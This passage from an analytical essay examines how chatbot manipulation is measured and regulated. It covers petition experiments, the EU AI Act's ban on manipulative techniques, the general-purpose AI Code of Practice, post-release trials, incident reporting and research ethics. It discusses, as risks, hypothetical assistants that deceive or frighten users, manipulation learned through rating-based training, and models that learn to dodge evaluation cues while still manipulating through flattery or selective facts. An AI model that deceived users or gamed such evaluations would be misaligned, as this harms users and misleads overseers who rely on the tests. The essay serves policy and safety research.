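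Irregular beats did predict death, but the drugs also affected the heart in other ways. A surrogate can therefore correlate strongly with the outcome and still lead us to the wrong conclusion about a treatment. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter test in 1989, which requires the surrogate to capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. If it does, then once we know a patient's surrogate result, learning which treatment they received should not improve our prediction of whether they will die.

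Researchers can rarely confirm directly that a surrogate is valid, so they usually compare many trials to see whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome. Blood pressure is a fairly good surrogate for stroke. Across many trials and several types of drug, larger reductions in blood pressure have generally prevented more strokes.

Belief change was a poor surrogate for action in the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, because chatbots that changed opinions more did not reliably collect more signatures. In the 2025 experiment, chatbots instructed to argue from facts raised support for the petitions by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for chatbots given a varied set of other persuasive instructions. Yet the two groups increased signing by nearly the same amount, about 12 and 13 percentage points respectively. A developer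 who measured only opinions would have judged the chatbots with the varied instructions much less influential.

In the 2026 experiment, the effects of the eight strategies on support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and some were not statistically significant. Yet every strategy raised signing by at least 16 percentage points. A test that measured only beliefs could therefore have missed a chatbot's influence on what people did.

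This evidence concerns petitions, and belief change may be a better surrogate for other actions, such as voting. Someone who will vote anyway only has to change their preference, whereas someone who supports a petition still has to sign it. Testing this would require many trials that measure both the belief and the action.

A signature is also a surrogate measure if the real concern is whether people will leave their jobs or stop taking medicine. The same chats can have different effects even on small actions. In the 2026 experiment, the persuasive chats raised the share of people who signed the petition by 19.7 points, but the share who gave their charity earnings to its sponsor instead of an alternative charity rose by only 6.1 points. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to higher-stakes behaviour such as vaccination or dieting.

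### What European rules ask for

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and cause them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it. Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

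The AI Act's wording includes a counterfactual, but regulators don't have to prove it as a court would. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025 and not binding on the courts, interpret the Act as requiring a "plausible" or "reasonably likely" causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. The effects need not have fully materialised if scientific knowledge and information about the system's real-life impact sufficiently indicate that they are likely.

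The Commission borrows this approach from consumer law, where an authority only has to show that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision. The Commission also allows an authority to consider particular individuals when the average person is not a suitable standard, for example because the chatbot tailors its manipulation to each user. One of its examples is a well-being chatbot that encourages excessive exercise without rest or water. The prohibition can apply if some users can be expected to follow this advice and suffer a heart attack, even though the provider did not intend the harm.

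In Petra's case, the assistant's false claim about her bonus might be an incidental error, which the Commission would often not treat as a deceptive technique if the provider had warned users and installed safeguards. Her case would be stronger if the model had learned to play on people's fears because doing so earned better ratings during training, since the prohibition can cover manipulation learned this way even if nobody intended it.

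The guidelines also exclude harm caused by outside factors the provider could not foresee or control, such as a user becoming depressed over events in their personal life. This exclusion is a legal response to confounding. A provider would find it harder to rely on the exclusion if the user had told the chatbot about those events.

Krook argues that the Act is unlikely to prevent harm from prolonged chatbot conversations, because each exchange can seem insignificant. The Commission's interpretation partly addresses this, since it allows for psychological harm that accumulates and does not require the harm to appear by a particular time. But an authority would still need evidence about months of conversation, which a short trial can't provide.

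The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) appeared in May, before there was much practice to show how strong the evidence must be. The regulation's prohibitions had applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them did not apply until 2 August 2026. National governments told the Commission that they lacked practical experience and concrete cases.

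### The Code of Practice

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models are more specific about testing, through a voluntary code for providers of the most capable models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. It defines this as enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. That definition fits a propaganda campaign better than Petra's assistant. But signatories must also consider other possible risks, including risks to public mental health, so the Code covers ordinary users to some extent.

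The Code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Providers can demonstrate internal validity with large enough samples, adequate statistical power and control of confounding, and external validity by documenting how the test differs from real use. They also have to define measurable levels of risk and leave a safety margin when they judge whether a model is acceptable. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro would be hard to defend against these requirements, because the evaluation had 421 participants across two chatbots and Google published no figure for its threshold.

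Following the Code does not conclusively prove that a company complies with the AI Act. The AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, can enforce the rules for their providers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August*.

### Why a regulator and a court can disagree

A regulator can act on a risk to future users, but a court hearing a compensation claim needs to know whether the chatbot harmed the claimant, so the same evidence can be strong for one purpose and weak for the other.

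If reliable evidence showed that a chatbot raised the yearly suicide rate among 100 million users from 10 to 11.3 per 100,000, a regulator would have an obvious reason to intervene, because the chatbot would be causing at least 1,300 extra deaths a year. But for any one of the 11,300 deaths, a court could infer from these rates only that the probability of necessity (the chance that the death would not have happened without the chatbot) was at least 12 per cent, so every family could lose its case without other evidence.

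The reverse can happen when a harmful reply is very rare. Suppose the assistant makes its false claim about bonuses once in a million conversations. A trial would probably miss the error, and a regulator might reasonably give it low priority. Petra could still prove that it cost her the bonus if her messages and her employer's records were clear enough.

"Reasonably likely" is also ambiguous when a harm is rare, because it could refer to harm to a particular user or to anyone among all users. An increase of 1.3 deaths per 100,000 makes death unlikely for any particular user but almost certain for someone among 100 million. The Commission's exercise example suggests that likely harm to someone can be enough, since the example depends on what "certain users" will do. The guidelines give no minimum number or probability.

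### Better trials before release

Developers could learn much more by comparing the new model, in the same trial, with the current model, a human adviser and a chat about a neutral subject. Only the comparison with the current model would show whether an update made the model more manipulative. The Code already calls for providers to report how a model's scores compare with human baselines, where applicable.

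Human advisers would be the largest expense. To detect a two-percentage-point change in the resignation rate, each group would need about 3,800 people. At half an hour per conversation, the advisers would work about 1,900 hours. A smaller group would be enough if the developer only wanted to detect large differences between the model and the advisers.

Trials should also record actions, preferably in decisions that participants were already facing. For example, researchers could recruit office workers who were thinking about a career change and record whether they booked a real appointment with a careers adviser, instead of paying people to consider an invented investment. A booking is still a surrogate for resigning, but it is a closer one than a rating from 0 to 100, and participants can cancel it.

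A follow-up a month later would show whether people had kept their appointments or changed their minds. It would add little to the cost of recruiting them, but dropout can bias the result. Researchers can reduce this bias by paying more for the final survey and, with permission, checking bookings directly instead of relying on replies.

Preregistration would keep researchers from presenting the most convenient result as the one they had always planned to test, because they publish their main outcomes, comparisons and sample size before collecting data. In a trial with 24 comparisons, about one would be statistically significant by chance even if the model had no effect. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered their petition experiments. A developer worried about revealing an unreleased product could file the plan with a regulator and publish it with the results.

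### Trials and monitoring after release

Trials of rare harms are impossible before a chatbot's release, but a popular chatbot has enough users to make them possible afterwards. A trial with two groups of ten million people would involve 2.5 per cent of the 800 million weekly users that ChatGPT had in 2025.

The Code suggests releasing a model gradually and expanding access as evidence from monitoring comes in. If the company chose the early users at random, the staged rollout would also be an experiment. The company could also give a new safeguard to randomly chosen users first, such as a suggestion that they wait a day before sending a resignation letter. Where random assignment isn't possible, researchers could use target trial emulation instead.

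Some safeguards may have unexpected effects, which is another reason to randomise them. The Commission treats visible labels on chatbots as a way to reduce deception, but Krook cites evidence that labelling an AI can increase people's trust in it. A company couldn't withhold a label that the law requires, but it could test different wordings.

Even in a large trial, the company can see its users' messages but usually can't see whether those users resigned, entered hospital or died. To find out, it would need surveys or, with a suitable legal basis, links to official records. Users can also switch to another chatbot. If switching halved the difference between the groups, the trial would need about four times as many people.

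CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office told signatories at a July 2026 meeting that information about real use can complement tests before release. Outside researchers could use such information to check a company's conclusions. The Code entitles independent evaluators to free access to certain versions of a model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, but not to users' conversations. Without the conversations, they can show that a model tends to endorse delusions, but not how often it did so with real users or what happened next.

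In medicine, doctors' reports can also reveal harms that nobody planned to study. In trials of RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, 5 of about 10,000 vaccinated infants developed a dangerous bowel obstruction, compared with 1 of about 4,600 others. The difference could easily have been due to chance. After the vaccine's American launch in 1998, doctors reported further cases to a national database, and in July 1999 health officials recommended suspending its use. Larger studies then confirmed the risk, which researchers estimated at roughly 1 in 10,000.

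A database for chatbot harm could work similarly. Suppose 3 per cent of the reports about one model describe worsening delusions, compared with 1 per cent of those about other models. The difference would be a reason to investigate, but it would not show that the model tripled the risk, because nobody knows how many cases of harm went unreported, and a news story about that model could prompt more reports.

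The obstruction was also easier to connect to the vaccine than a suicide is to a chatbot, because it was unusual and often occurred within two weeks of a dose given on a known date. Reports about chatbots would need to include when the conversations began and, where possible, what the person was like beforehand.

Signatories to the Code must already report serious incidents to the AI Office. If they establish or reasonably suspect that their model led to a death or to serious harm to mental or physical health, they must submit an initial report. The deadline is 10 days after learning of the model's involvement for a death, and 15 days for serious harm. They must later add an analysis of the causes, including the model's outputs and the inputs that produced them. Reporting does not count as an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies more willing to report uncertain cases.

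The main weakness is that the deadline starts only when the company becomes aware of the incident. Signatories must look for cases in sources such as police and media reports, but these tend to miss people whose families never read the chat log. Coroners and psychiatrists could fill some of this gap by routinely asking about chatbot use and reporting suspected cases.

### Consent, privacy and independence

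People do not agree to take part in an experiment just by opening a chatbot. Facebook faced this objection in 2014, when researchers reported that they had altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether this affected the emotions those users expressed. Many people were angry that the researchers had not asked the users for consent.

One defence of testing product changes on users without asking them is that companies change their products constantly, and giving a change to everybody is no kinder than giving it to a random half. Michelle Meyer and colleagues found in 2019 that people often object to an experiment comparing two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. This defence is convincing only when the company has no good reason to think one version is worse, so it would not justify withholding a safeguard that already appeared to save lives. For riskier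 tests, companies should ask permission and randomise only among those who agree. The comparison would remain fair, though the result might not apply to people who refused.

Privacy is a harder problem for logs, because users write about illness, sex and crime, and about other people who never consented. A distinctive story can still identify someone after names are removed. Researchers could instead analyze the logs inside a secure system that releases only totals. They could still count how often a model brought up suicide before the user did. Linking a person's log to hospital records should generally require consent, and the people who give it may differ from those who don't.

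If manipulating people wrongs them even when it fails, a researcher who tests manipulative replies on volunteers in a trial wrongs those volunteers. Telling them exactly what to expect would defeat the purpose of the trial. Researchers can partly address this by warning volunteers that a chatbot may try to mislead them on some topics and asking them to consent to not knowing when, but the warning may make them more sceptical than ordinary users.

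Explaining the deception afterwards also helps. In a study supervised by a Google DeepMind review board chaired by independent academics, Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a written explanation and a compulsory comprehension quiz. But Lee Ross and colleagues showed in 1975 that people can go on believing false feedback about their abilities even after learning that researchers invented it. A careful trial would therefore measure beliefs again after the explanation.

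The EU AI Act allows for such research. It exempts systems developed solely for scientific research and testing done before a product reaches the market, though ethical standards and data protection law still apply. The testing exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, for which the Act has separate rules that require free and informed consent.

Developers who test their own models can choose an easy task, a persuasive comparison or a sample too small to reveal a problem, without falsifying anything. They also know their models best and can test them before anyone else has access. The Code therefore requires independent evaluators as well as the developer's own tests. A developer can skip the independent evaluators if its model is no riskier than one already judged safe, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified.

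Under the Code, evaluators must not depend financially on the developer, which may be difficult for a small firm that relies on testing contracts. A public fund, paid for by a levy on developers, could separate evaluators' income from their findings. When evaluators test a model after release, the Code normally prevents the developer from delaying publication by more than 30 business days. Developers must also give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples would help the office notice a badly designed test but would not replace a second trial.

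### Acting on manipulative language alone

Because evidence of serious harm comes so late, a regulator might decide to act on a model's propensity to manipulate, regardless of the effect on users. The moral reason for doing so is that manipulation, according to Akbulut and colleagues, does process harm even when it fails. If they are right, a reply that invents a deadline to make Petra resign wrongs her even if she dismisses it.

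A developer can observe a model's replies before release, but not its effect on a particular user, which hasn't happened yet. Users would lose almost nothing if developers removed invented deadlines and false promises, so it would make little sense to wait for proof of harm before doing so.

The moral argument is less secure when the manipulator is software. If a colleague tried to frighten Petra into resigning and failed, we might say he had wronged her by treating her with contempt. But a language model may have no attitude towards her, in which case the complaint is better directed at the developer, who exposed her to a risk it could have reduced. How serious that exposure is depends partly on how likely and how severe the harm is, which we can't infer from propensity alone.

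Acting on cues can also do harm. Somebody who describes crushing chest pain needs to hear that they could die if they don't call an ambulance. An automated judge might count this as an appeal to fear, and a developer trying to lower the model's score might train it to give a milder warning. A model could also learn to avoid the listed cues while influencing people through flattery or selective facts, which would lower its score without benefiting users.

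The evidence required should depend on what the regulator or developer intends to do. A high rate of clearly deceptive replies is enough reason to retrain a model. Banning it under Article 5 requires more, because the technique must also be capable of distorting behaviour and reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Given what Shen and colleagues found, a low rate of deceptive replies is not enough reason to call a model safe.
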